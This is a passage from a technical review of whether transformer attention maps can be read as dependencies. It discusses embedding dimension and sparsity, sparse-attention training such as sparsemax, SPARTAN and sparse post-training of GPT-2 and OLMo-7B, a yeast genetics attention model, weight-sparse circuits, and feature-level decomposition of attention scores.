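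*Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) also attributes sparse attention to gaps between scores, treating the scores as independent draws from a Gaussian. The largest of L draws lies roughly √(2 ln L) standard deviations above the mean, or 3.8 for 1,164 positions. If the standard deviation is 1, the top position gets only about 2% of the attention weight. The usual division by √d_k keeps the standard deviation near 1 for random queries and keys of any dimension, so a smaller dimension doesn't make an untrained head's attention sparser.

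A low rank doesn't prevent sharp attention either. Suppose every query and key has two components, and the 1,164 keys are evenly spaced around a circle. A query that points at one key scores highest there, and the two neighbouring keys have the next-highest scores. Lengthening the vectors widens the gap. Once the product of the query and key lengths reaches about 200,000, the chosen key has 90% of the weight. Since each query can point at any key, a score table of rank two can produce an attention matrix close to any pattern with one target per row.

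Two dimensions do limit which groups of keys a query can attend to together. A query can't split its weight evenly between two keys on opposite sides of this circle, because the keys between them would score higher than both.

### Short vectors overlap

With one-hot embeddings, each feature has its own coordinate, so the dot product of two different features is zero. When there are fewer dimensions than features, the features overlap. Two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/√d in size, which is 0.29 at d = 12. An unrelated feature can therefore get 0.29 of the score of a perfect match, and with over a thousand unrelated features, a few will get much more.

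The table shows the calculation for 1,164 features, assuming that the matching key points in exactly the same direction as the query and the other keys point in random directions. The last column is the score the matching key needs, on average, to get 90% of the weight.

| Embedding dimension | Typical overlap | Largest of 1,163 overlaps | Matching score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 18 |
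| 30 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 11.2 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 10.3 |
| 1,164 (one-hot) | 0 | 0 | 9.3 |

A low dimension therefore makes sparse attention harder to achieve. Training can overcome this by increasing the norms of the queries and keys or by finding better directions for them than random ones, but the geometry itself does not favor sparsity in a small model.

### What a small dimension does limit

Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, argue that small heads restrict which attention patterns a layer can express. They propose making the head size equal to the length of the input, which let them train models with smaller embeddings. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) gives the simple example that a low-rank head cannot compute the plain dot product of two input vectors as its score.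 In its experiments, transformers failed to infer a regression rule from examples in their input unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension.

In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) asks how many relations a single layer can store. The relations form a directed graph, and the layer must recover the neighbours of each feature that appears in the input. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of key components across all heads must grow in proportion to the number of relations divided by the embedding dimension. Halving the embedding dimension roughly doubles the number of key components required. In controlled experiments, recovery changed abruptly near the predicted capacity. Dividing the same number of key components among several heads increased capacity because it reduced interference between overlapping embeddings.

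A layer that exceeds its capacity makes errors about which features are related. These errors make its attention matrix a less accurate map of dependencies, but don't necessarily make it sparser.

For linear attention, Ustaomeroglu and Qu give a bound that shows which sets of relations suffer most. Besides their exact result for d = |S|, they prove that with a smaller d, and an output of at most d components, the error at each position can be kept to at most

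ζ L σ_{d+1}(F).

Here F is the table of true effects f(α, β) between all pairs of features, L is the sequence length, and ζ is the length of the longest vector w(β). The singular values σ_1, σ_2, … are the strengths of the independent patterns that make up F, in decreasing order. If the output has more than d components, the values add a second error term.

Suppose 1,164 features form 12 groups of 97, and each feature affects every member of its own group equally. F then has 12 nonzero singular values, so d = 12 represents it exactly. Now suppose instead that each feature affects exactly one partner, and no two features share a partner. All 1,164 singular values equal 1, and the bound doesn't improve until d reaches 1,164. A small d therefore represents large groups of related features better than sparse pairs. Softmax attention can do better on the pairs, as in the circle example, because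 it turns small differences in score into large differences in weight.

### A theorem about representing sparse patterns

In *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021) prove that a dimension d growing only with the logarithm of the sequence length is enough to approximate any sparse attention matrix. They assume the sparsity, having observed it in a trained DistilBERT, so their result does not show that a small d makes attention sparse.

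The theorem covers matrices with at most k nonzero entries in each row and column, where the nonzero entries in a row differ by at most a factor of γ. In the approximation, every entry that should be zero must be less than ε_1 times each nonzero entry in its row, and the ratios among nonzero entries must be right to within a factor of e^ε_2. A sufficient dimension is

d ≥ (32k² / ε_2²) × max(ln γ − ln ε_1 + ε_2, 1)² × (2 ln L + ln(L − 1) + ln 2).

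The proof constructs the queries and keys in three steps:

1. Write down a table of scores that would produce the desired matrix, with zeros for the absent links and larger numbers for the others.
2. Factor this table exactly into one long vector for each row and one for each column.
3. Project the long vectors onto d/2 random directions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such projections nearly preserve dot products. If a draw of directions is too inaccurate, draw again.

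The input at each position is its shortened row vector followed by its shortened column vector. The query matrix selects the first half and the key matrix selects the second, so the head's weights are the same for every target pattern. All the information about the pattern is in the inputs, which Likhosherstov and colleagues construct to fit it. The theorem shows that suitable inputs exist, but not whether training would find them.

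This matters for deeper layers, whose inputs come from earlier layers. For a deeper layer to produce a sparse pattern that depends on the whole sequence, the earlier layers have to mix information about that pattern into the vectors, and the theorem doesn't limit this mixing.

The constants in the formula are large. With one link per row and the tolerances that Likhosherstov and colleagues used in their simulations (ε_1 = 0.15 and ε_2 = 1.41), the formula gives about 3,850 dimensions for 1,164 positions. The theorem also requires the dimension d to be at most twice the number of positions L, or 2,328, so it does not apply at this length.

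These tolerances are also too loose to concentrate the weight on the right entry. If 1,163 unwanted entries are each just under 0.15 times the right one, the right one gets only about 0.6% of the weight. Guaranteeing it 90% requires ε_1 = 1/10,467, which raises the bound to about 40,000. Because ε_1 has to shrink as the sequence gets longer, a bound that guarantees a fixed share of the weight grows with the cube of ln L rather than with ln L.

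Much smaller dimensions can work. In simulations with 512 to 3,072 positions, the smallest successful d was below the bound and followed a logarithmic curve in all 12 settings. One example with 512 positions used d = 300. With one target per row, the circle needs only two components per query and key, but the vectors must have very large magnitudes. We can't tell from these constructions how sparse a trained 12-dimensional model will be.

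### Do narrower models attend more sparsely?

The closest direct test comes from transformers that work on graphs. Shirzad, Velingker and colleagues (2024) wanted to train a narrow network with little compute, then train a wide network using only the links that received attention in the narrow one (*Even Sparser Graph Transformers*). This works only if narrow and wide networks attend to similar positions.

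Shirzad and colleagues trained four-layer networks on two graphs, Actor and Amazon-Photo, with widths from 4 to 64 and 100 random starts per width. Each node could attend to its neighbours in the graph and, in some runs, also to itself and to randomly added neighbours. They used the energy distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare the attention weights. Even the weights at width 4 were much closer to those at width 64 than equal or random weights were.

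If a small width caused sparsity, the narrowest networks should have had clearly more concentrated attention. Shirzad and colleagues did find that concentration varied with width, but they also used different learning rates and temperature schedules for different widths, and they list these among the possible causes, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of width. In both the narrowest and the widest networks, the ten largest weights often summed to well below 1. They suggest this is because many nodes have near-duplicates, which share the weight among them.

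Their method sharpens attention separately, by dividing the scores by a temperature that falls from 1 to 0.05 during training. This multiplies every gap between scores by up to 20. In the example of 1,164 positions, the gap needed for one position to get 90% of the weight drops from 9.3 to 0.46 at the final temperature. This step would be unnecessary if narrow networks were sparse by nature.

Shirzad and colleagues also prove that, for a graph of n nodes, queries and keys whose number of components is proportional to log n can approximate the attention weights of a wide network. *A Theory for Compressibility of Graph Transformers for Transductive Learning* (2024) extends this kind of result, under further assumptions, to networks that are narrow throughout. If a narrow network reproduces a wide one's attention, its attention is about as sparse, so these theorems support using narrow networks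 as substitutes but give no reason to expect sparser attention from them. Like the theorem of Likhosherstov and colleagues, they establish that suitable weights exist, and their error bounds grow with each layer.

Language models offer weaker evidence in the same direction. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) compares two Qwen3 models with the same number of layers and heads but very different widths. Their attention entropy, which is low when the weight is concentrated, follows a very similar pattern across layers and heads. LLaMA3.2-1B has a different pattern. Models from one family share more than the number of layers and heads, so this comparison can't show what determines the pattern, but the large difference in width had little visible effect.

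*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on longer sequences have sparser attention, even when all the models process inputs of the same length. Attention sinks may account for some of this sparsity, since Barbero and colleagues found that they are stronger after training on longer texts. A row with 95% of its weight on a sink is sparse but shows little about dependencies.

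The nominal dimension can also overstate how many dimensions the attention scores use. *Loki* (2024) measured how many directions account for 90% of the variance in the key, query and value vectors of Llama2-7B and Llama3-70B. Keys and queries needed relatively few in all layers, while values needed considerably more, often close to the full number. Wide models can therefore already compute their scores in a low-dimensional space, so reducing the embedding dimension may constrain the values more than the scores.

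### Would sparsity keep deeper layers readable?

Even a perfectly sparse attention matrix can appear to link the wrong features. Suppose a model has no residual connections. In layer 1, position 1 gives all its weight to position 3, so position 1 then holds only feature 3. In layer 2, position 2 gives all its weight to position 1. The layer 2 attention matrix appears to link features 2 and 1, but position 2 receives feature 3.

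Sparsity makes it easier to trace where information came from. If each position draws on three sources per layer and has a residual connection, it holds at most 4 input features after one layer and 16 after two. A second-layer score combines at most 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of features, compared with about 1.35 million if every position held all 1,164 features. But a reader still has to trace the routes through the first layer.

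Small embeddings make this tracing harder because 12 coordinates for 1,164 features leave little room to keep the contributions of different positions separate. Nichani and colleagues' model kept them separate, and BERT may do so too.

For example, suppose a position holds the sum of two features whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Each has a dot product of 1 with the sum. At d = 12, the best match among the unrelated features typically has a dot product of √2 × 0.79 = 1.12, which is higher than that of either feature actually in the sum. At d = 50, the best unrelated match typically has a dot product of only 0.62, so the two real features stand out. Trained vectors aren't random, but the example shows that a smaller dimension can make even a mixture of two features harder to read.

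### A three-layer model of yeast genetics

*Inferring genotype-phenotype maps using attention models* (Rijal, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model close to the case in question. The model uses yeast's genes to predict how fast it grows, based on about 100,000 offspring of a laboratory strain and a vineyard strain. The two parent strains differ at 41,594 places in the genome, known as loci. Neighbouring loci are usually inherited together, so the researchers kept 1,164 of them, no two with a correlation above 0.94.

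Each position in the model holds one locus. Its embedding is a learned vector of d numbers, multiplied by +1 or −1 depending on which parent the locus came from. Three attention layers follow, with no residual connections, no feed-forward networks and no division of the scores by √d_k. The prediction is a weighted sum of the components of the final vectors.

Rijal and colleagues tried d = 2, 12, 30 and 50 to balance the interactions the model could capture against the computation needed. All four gave good predictions. d = 30 worked best for simulated traits with strong four-way interactions, and they used d = 12 for the real yeast data. They expect more complex traits to need a larger d, although too large a d makes training difficult. The comparison measured prediction accuracy, not whether attention became sparser as d fell.

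They also fed one-hot vectors directly into the attention layers, which raised the dimension to 1,165. This version predicted slightly less well, but it also had two layers instead of three and a learning rate ten times lower, so the difference can't be attributed to dimension alone. Better prediction with small embeddings also doesn't imply more readable attention. For 1,000 loci and d = 12, the compressed model has 25,297 parameters, compared with 500,501 for a regression with a coefficient for every pair. Having fewer parameters can help prediction by forcing pairs of loci to share them, but this sharing doesn't help someone who wants a separate number for each pair.

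### What each layer learns

According to Rijal and colleagues, the first layer learns direct interactions between pairs of loci, while deeper layers combine signals from three or more. This matches the common reading of attention, but their mathematical appendix shows that it is too simple. They used three layers because adding more did not improve the predictions.

The appendix examines one layer with one-hot inputs. The score between loci i and j is x_i x_j α_ij, where x_i and x_j are +1 or −1 and α_ij is learned. Although every score is a pairwise product, when Rijal and colleagues expand the prediction as a series, they find terms with one locus, three loci and so on, but no pairwise terms.

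A symmetry explains this. If every x changes sign, each score x_i x_j α_ij stays the same, so the attention weights don't change, but all the values change sign. Apart from a constant, the prediction must therefore change sign too. A pairwise term such as x_1x_2 keeps its sign when both inputs flip, so the prediction can't contain one. The same argument applies to compressed embeddings and to any number of these layers. Every entry of a first-layer attention matrix can thus depend on a pair of loci even when the model's prediction has no pairwise interactions.

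Rijal and colleagues fix this by adding a component that is always 1 to every embedding. For a version without the softmax, they show that the coefficient of x_i x_j is then the sum of two parts. Only one contains α_ij, the part of the score specific to that pair, so two loci can interact in the prediction even when α_ij is zero. With the softmax, a single layer also produces interactions among three or more loci, so higher-order interactions don't require deeper layers, as the results for ESM-2 also showed.

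### The yeast attention maps

Rijal and colleagues found their models' attention maps hard to interpret. The maps they show come from a version with d = 12 that covers all 18 growth conditions at once, with separate vectors for the conditions. They contrast this with protein models, whose maps often match protein structure, and suggest that the continuous output or the complexity of the biology may explain the difference.

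The model's design and the way the maps were made are other possible explanations. Without residual connections, a position keeps information about its own locus only if it attends to itself, so the labels on the second and third maps may no longer fit. Each map is also an average over all the test offspring. Suppose α_ij = 2 and the other parts of the score are zero. The exponential of the score is 7.4 when the two loci come from the same parent and 0.14 when they don't. If each case occurs half the time, the average is 3.8, and α_ij = −2 gives the same average. The averaged map therefore can't show whether the link is stronger when the loci come from the same parent or from different parents. For loci usually inherited together, the average is much closer to the same-parent value, so the map also reflects inheritance patterns.

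Changing the inputs gave a clearer result. In simulated data with 100 relevant loci, Rijal and colleagues switched one locus at a time and compared the predicted change in the trait with the true change. The attention model was particularly good at predicting how the effect of a locus depended on the other loci. So a model with small embeddings can learn such interactions, even if its attention maps don't show them clearly.

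The yeast model shows that a small d is not enough to make attention readable. It is weaker evidence on whether sparsity is enough, because its attention may not have been sparse.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied the embedding dimension while measuring both the sparsity of each layer and its recovery of known dependencies. Adler varied dimension and measured the recovery of known relations, but only within a single layer. Shirzad and colleagues varied width and measured concentration in four layers, but had no list of true dependencies. Their closest result counts against the claim that low dimension keeps attention readable, because wider networks gave more attention to real links on Amazon-Photo, where neighbouring nodes tend to belong to the same category. Real links mattered less on Actor, where neighbours are often unlike each other.

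The missing experiment would use artificial data with known interactions among two, three and four features. Researchers would train models with d from 2 up to the number of features, keeping the number of layers and heads fixed and tuning the learning rate separately for each d. In every layer, they would measure the effective number of positions each row attends to, excluding sinks, and how well the largest weights match the known interactions. They would also change one input at a time to check that the model had learned those interactions.

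A second set of runs would hold d fixed and vary the softmax temperature, which changes sparsity without changing the embeddings. If models with equally sparse attention recovered the links equally well whatever their dimension, sparsity would be the cause of any improvement. If the lower-dimensional models still did worse, overlap between features would be the likely reason. Rijal and colleagues already have most of what this test needs: simulated traits with known four-way interactions, three-layer models, and four values of d. They would need to add traits with pairwise interactions and compare each layer's attention matrix with the true interactions.

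## Does training a model to attend sparsely make its deeper layers readable?

A small embedding dimension doesn't reliably make attention sparse, but training can. Researchers either replace the softmax with a function that outputs exact zeros or penalise the number of links between positions. The results appear to conflict. In one study, sparse attention was no better a guide to the influential inputs than ordinary attention. In another, it reduced the number of heads behind a prediction from more than forty to five.

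### Exact zeros instead of small weights

Softmax weights are never exactly zero. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) uses a family of functions called α-entmax, which turns the scores s_j in a row into weights

p_j = [(α − 1)s_j − τ]₊^(1/(α−1)).

The plus sign means that negative numbers become zero, and the threshold τ is the number that makes the weights sum to 1. As α approaches 1, the function becomes the softmax. At α = 2 it is called sparsemax. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the weights are:

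| Function | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| α-entmax with α = 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*AdaSplash-2* (2026) points out that the pattern of zeros depends on the input. Sparsemax also removes some of the competition between positions. Raising the third score from 0 to 1 lowers the first softmax weight from 0.67 to 0.58 but leaves the sparsemax weights unchanged. A variant called sparsegen adds a setting λ. In its simplest form, it divides the scores by 1 − λ before applying sparsemax, so a larger λ widens the gaps between them and produces more zeros.

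### Gates and penalties

*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) instead puts a gate on every link. The gate between positions i and j is open with probability σ(q_i · k_j), where σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of open links, which training can penalise. Penalising the softmax weights themselves would be less effective, because information can still pass through a link whose weight is tiny.

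*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds such gates to existing language models. The gates multiply the softmax weights, so the remaining weights in each row need not sum to 1, and all of a head's links can be closed.

A position can still have influence when its gate is closed. In this design the softmax runs over every position, so a score behind a closed gate can change the weight of an open link. The gate also depends on both positions it connects. For example, two billiard balls that are far apart do not affect each other's motion, but a model has to compare their locations to determine that.

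### Sparse attention over mixed vectors

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse attention can be traced back to a small set of influential words. They used three of Jain and Wallace's tasks: judging whole film reviews, judging single sentences from reviews, and sorting newsgroup posts by topic. For each task, they trained a recurrent network and a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. In both models, the encoder produces one hidden vector per word, and a final attention step combines these vectors for the classifier. The sparse function they describe applies to this final step, after the encoder has mixed information from different words.

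They first used gradients to measure each word's share in each hidden vector, much as Brunner and colleagues did for BERT. They summarised the result as an entropy between 0, when one word has all the influence, and 1, when all words have equal influence. The entropy ranged from 0.46 to 0.93 across models and tasks, and from 0.71 to 0.76 for film reviews. In a review of 179 words, an entropy of 0.72 is equivalent to 42 words having equal influence and the rest having none.

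They then compared the attention weights with two sets of gradients, one for the input words and one for the hidden vectors. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Model and task | Inputs, softmax | Inputs, sparsemax | Hidden vectors, softmax | Hidden vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, film reviews | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, newsgroup posts | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
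| Transformer, single sentences | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Recurrent, film reviews | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, newsgroup posts | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, single sentences | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

With sparsemax, attention usually tracked the importance of the hidden vectors better but that of the input words worse. Part of the improvement is automatic, because a hidden vector well below the threshold gets no weight and therefore has no gradient. When Meister and colleagues deleted hidden vectors instead, the transformer's attention correlated only weakly with the effect, at 0.05 to 0.25, whether it used softmax or sparsemax. On film reviews they also varied the sparsity parameter λ, and the correlation with the importance of the input words fell as attention became sparser.

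We would expect this pattern from mixing. Suppose the final step gives all its weight to position 2, whose hidden vector is 0.2 x_1 + 0.3 x_2 + 0.5 x_3. The attention row is 0, 1, 0, which correctly shows that the final step uses only one hidden vector. But word 3 contributes most to the result, and word 1 contributes too. With softmax, every word would also contribute directly through its own position. Sparsemax removes that direct contribution for most words, but they can still contribute through other positions, so the attention weights can agree less with the input words' contributions.

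Meister and colleagues also suggest that sparse attention may encourage the encoder to mix information more. Their own entropy measurements don't support this, because sparsemax lowered entropy slightly in five of six comparisons.

In a repeat of Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment, a second recurrent network, trained to attend differently, again matched the original's accuracy of 0.90 on film reviews. Changing the attention weights while keeping the original encoder frozen cut accuracy to 0.76. The second network's encoder had presumably moved the useful information to the positions where its own attention weights were high.

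They also measured how each word affected the prediction, to look for a small set of influential words without using attention. The influence remained spread over many words, however sparse the attention was. They write that it became more spread out as sparsity increased, but they report negative correlations between λ and the entropy, from −0.41 to −0.94, which would mean that the influence became more concentrated.

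*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) had reached a more favourable conclusion with a different test. Treviso and Martins gave a simple classifier only the words selected by sparse attention and had it guess the original recurrent network's prediction. On film reviews, sparsemax selected 13 words on average, and the classifier matched the network's prediction 93% of the time. With ten random words and a softmax version of the network, it matched 67% of the time.

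People who saw the selected words as a word cloud guessed the network's prediction correctly 88% of the time, but they did about as well (89%) with the five words that softmax weighted most. A reader can infer the prediction from a word like "terrible" even if the network drew its information from elsewhere, so these results are compatible with those of Meister and colleagues.

### Removing over 99% of the links from a language model

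Draye and colleagues wanted to make a model's internal routes simple enough to follow. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the larger OLMo-7B to minimise

Σ_ℓ E[number of open links in layer ℓ], subject to loss ≤ target.

The training procedure strengthens the penalty while the model predicts better than the target and weakens it when the model predicts worse.

| Model | Tokens per text | Original loss | Target loss | Links left |
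|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. The targets correspond to perplexities about 2% and 4% higher than the originals, so the models predicted text slightly less well. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a context of 8,192 tokens kept about 0.4% of its links and still found hidden facts in long texts about 92% of the time, as often as an ordinary version.

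Attention sinks largely disappeared from the sparse GPT-2. The first token received attention mainly in the first three layers and almost none from layer 5 on. This fits the idea that a sink acts as an off switch for a head, since a head with gates can close all its links instead.

The clearest example is a four-layer model with one head per layer that Draye and colleagues trained to add two-digit numbers. An ordinary version spread its attention over nearly all positions. In a version trained with the sparsity penalty, the first layer linked each digit of the answer to the two digits it had to add, and the second layer attended to the carry only when there was one.

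In 47 + 38, for example, the first layer matches 7 with 8 and 4 with 3, so its links map dependencies between input digits. The second layer brings in the carry from 7 + 8. That link is also easy to understand, but it represents a fact about two digits together, that 7 + 8 is at least 10, so labelling it with only one digit would leave out the other.

In the language models, Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that explained 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. To continue a repeated string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links.

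They also traced how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80% of the effect of "large" on the answer, compared with more than forty in the original. All five read from the position of "large" and write to the last position, but their keys depend on both "large" and "opposite". So even in the sparse model, the attention map shows a link to "large" but none to "opposite", although the link depends partly on that word.

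Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, take the results as a sign that much of ordinary attention may be redundant noise. That is only part of the explanation, because fine-tuning also created new routes through the sparse GPT-2 rather than just removing the original's weak links. For two tasks, Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two models and found an overlap of 40–50%. The individual links within matching heads overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. A map of the sparse model is therefore a poor guide to which links the original used.

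### Readable routes without sparse attention

A model can also have traceable routes while its attention stays spread out. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. That part had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the equivalent part of an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

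One of these models has to predict whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head in layer 2 attends almost equally to all earlier tokens, and its value is large only at opening brackets. Its output is therefore the average number of opening brackets per token, which the model uses to measure how deeply the list is nested. A later head turns this number into a yes-or-no decision. The layer 2 head's attention map would not show that its output depends on opening brackets, because the value vectors, not the attention weights, determine which tokens count.

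If this account is right, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones, because two opening brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the complete model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

Another circuit relies on mixing to track whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name into the position where the program creates the value. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 finds that position by matching the names. As in an induction head, the original token at that position doesn't explain why the head attends there.

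The search for small circuits can mislead. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the work with short stories. When one full model chooses between "he" and "she", a head attends strongly from the last word to a person's name. In the circuit that the search extracted, the same head attends equally to everything. The search even found a small circuit with over 95% accuracy on a nonsense task, which was to predict "is" after male names and "when" after female names.

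Drori blames the search method rather than sparse weights. The explanation of the bracket counter has better support, since the error it predicts also occurs in the complete model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids the search by examining single weights, and finds that many more of them have a simple explanation than do weights in ordinary models. However, according to Gao and colleagues, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

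### Few links can still lead to many inputs

Meister and colleagues asked whether attention identifies the influential inputs. Draye and colleagues and Gao and colleagues asked whether the routes inside a model are few enough to trace. A model can have few enough routes to trace even if its attention doesn't identify the influential inputs, because each position draws on more inputs with every layer.

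Suppose each position attends to exactly two others in every layer, and there are no residual connections. In layer 3, position 1 attends to positions 2 and 3. In layer 2, position 2 attends to 4 and 5, and position 3 attends to 6 and 7. In layer 1, positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 attend to 8 and 9, 10 and 11, 12 and 13, and 14 and 15, respectively. The layer 3 output at position 1 therefore depends on the eight input features at positions 8 to 15, but its row in the layer 3 attention matrix has only two nonzero entries, for positions 2 and 3.

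In general, k links per position allow up to kⁿ inputs after n layers. With a residual connection, each position also keeps what it held, so the limit becomes (k + 1)ⁿ:

| Links per position | 1 layer | 3 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 531,441 |
| 5 | 6 | 216 | about 2.2 billion |

The actual number of inputs cannot exceed the length of the text, and it is often lower because different routes can lead back to the same input. If every position attends only to the one before it, a position after 12 layers depends on 13 inputs rather than 4,096. But an attention score in the next layer compares two positions, so it can depend on the inputs that feed into both.

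By this measure, even the sparse language models are not very sparse. A text of 64 tokens has 2,080 possible links per head in GPT-2, counting links from a token to itself. Keeping 0.22% of them leaves about five per head, or roughly one per position across the 12 heads of a layer. One link per position in each of the 12 layers is enough, in principle, to connect a position to all 64 tokens.

OLMo-7B has 32 heads in each layer, so keeping 0.44% of its links leaves about 36 per position in each layer. If these all lead to different positions, one position could draw on up to 37² = 1,369 positions after two layers, counting the position itself, which is more than the 512 tokens in the text. The actual number may be much smaller, but we can't tell from the percentage of links left.

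### Penalising routes instead of links

Lei and colleagues designed SPARTAN with this problem in mind. It is a world model, which predicts how the objects in a scene will move next. Each position holds one object, and the aim is to find out which objects affect which at a given moment. If A_ℓ is the table of open gates in layer ℓ, with 1 for open and 0 for closed, the number of routes from each object to each other one is

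P = (I + A_L) · … · (I + A_2)(I + A_1).

This resembles attention rollout, but it counts routes instead of estimating shares. Training penalises the total number of routes while keeping prediction error at the level of a fully connected model's.

Penalising routes can favour a different network than penalising links. Suppose two networks where position 2 reads positions 3, 4 and 5 in the first layer. In the second layer, position 1 reads position 2 in the first network and position 6, which has read nothing, in the second. Both networks have four links. The first has seven routes between different positions, because position 1 also receives features 3, 4 and 5 through position 2, while the second has four.

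Lei and colleagues tested the method on two simulations with known causal links, a version of the game Pong and a physics world with objects such as balls, ladders and cannons. They counted how many links had to be added or removed to turn the model's graph into the true one. SPARTAN averaged 1.51 such changes in Pong and 1.17 in the physics world. An ordinary transformer averaged 6.37 and 6.29, even though the researchers had used the true graphs to choose the best cut-off for its attention weights. SPARTAN also predicted slightly better in both simulations.

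The ordinary transformer did worse because its training didn't penalize irrelevant links. If only one object affects the ball, a model needs to put some weight on that object, but it can still put more weight on others. In Pong, for example, its map included a link from the score to the ball.

SPARTAN therefore comes closest to a deep model whose attention identifies the relevant inputs, but the setting was favourable. The scenes contained few objects, and the researchers gave the model each object separately instead of letting it find them in the image. They did not prove that the method finds the true graph in general. On real traffic, where people had labelled which vehicles mattered, its average error was 6.84 links, compared with 10.6 for the ordinary model.

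*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the same count of routes to connect the parameters of a physical system to the components they affect. Draye and colleagues use SPARTAN's gates in their language models but penalise the links in each layer separately, so their training would treat the two four-link networks as equally sparse.

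## Can deep attention be read as dependencies between learned features instead?

A deep attention matrix is a poor map of input features largely because its labels are incomplete. One way to address this is to keep the attention scores but relabel each vector with its learned features, the properties it currently represents, such as "a name" or "the previous token was 'Aunt'".

### From one score to a sum over feature pairs

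The approach assumes that a vector is roughly a sum of learned features, each of which is a direction d_m multiplied by a strength f_m. At position i,

y_i = Σ_m f_m(i) d_m + b + r_i,

where b is a constant vector and r_i is whatever the features fail to reproduce. The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that researchers train to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strong.

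Putting this sum into the attention score gives

s_ij = y_iᵀWy_j = Σ_m Σ_n f_m(i) f_n(j) d_mᵀWd_n + terms that contain b or r.

The coefficient d_mᵀWd_n measures how strongly feature m in the query responds to feature n in the key. It depends only on the head's weights and the dictionary, so it stays the same from one text to the next, while the feature strengths change. The earlier expansion into pairs of input features was exact only without a nonlinear step between the layers. This expansion works at any depth because it doesn't depend on how the model produced the vectors. However, layer normalisation rescales each vector, so one has to treat its scale as fixed for the text in question, and with rotary encoding W depends on the distance between the two positions.

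Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied the expansion to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their texts mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". Suppose the second "Mary" has two features, "Mary" with strength 2 and "name of an aunt or uncle" with strength 1. At "Sue", let "token after 'Mary'" have strength 1 and "name of an aunt or uncle" strength 3. With made-up coefficients, the score splits as follows:

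| Query feature | Key feature | Product of strengths | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | token after "Mary" | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| "Mary" | name of aunt or uncle | 6 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| name of aunt or uncle | token after "Mary" | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| name of aunt or uncle | name of aunt or uncle | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The total is 4.5. An attention matrix shows one link from "Mary" to "Sue", but the table shows two separate reasons for it. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in the real model, with two strong matching pairs and no strong cross terms. They also found the constant part of the query responded to name features in general, so these heads favour names whatever the current token is.

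*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) separates out general preferences for certain tokens by splitting each query and key into an average part and a specific part, which gives four terms per attention score. The term that combines the average query with the specific key identifies tokens that attract attention from every position, much like the rare tokens in GPT-2's first layer. Only the term that combines the specific query with the specific key describes a relation between two positions.

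### Testing a pair by changing it

A list of large terms is only a description, so Kamath and colleagues also changed the features to see how the model's output changed. In a similar text about an Aunt Sally, the heads that find "Sally" respond to two features, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers weakened the aunt-and-uncle feature at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their scores. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

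They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of all heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one takes over. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they had to do it in fewer than half as many heads.

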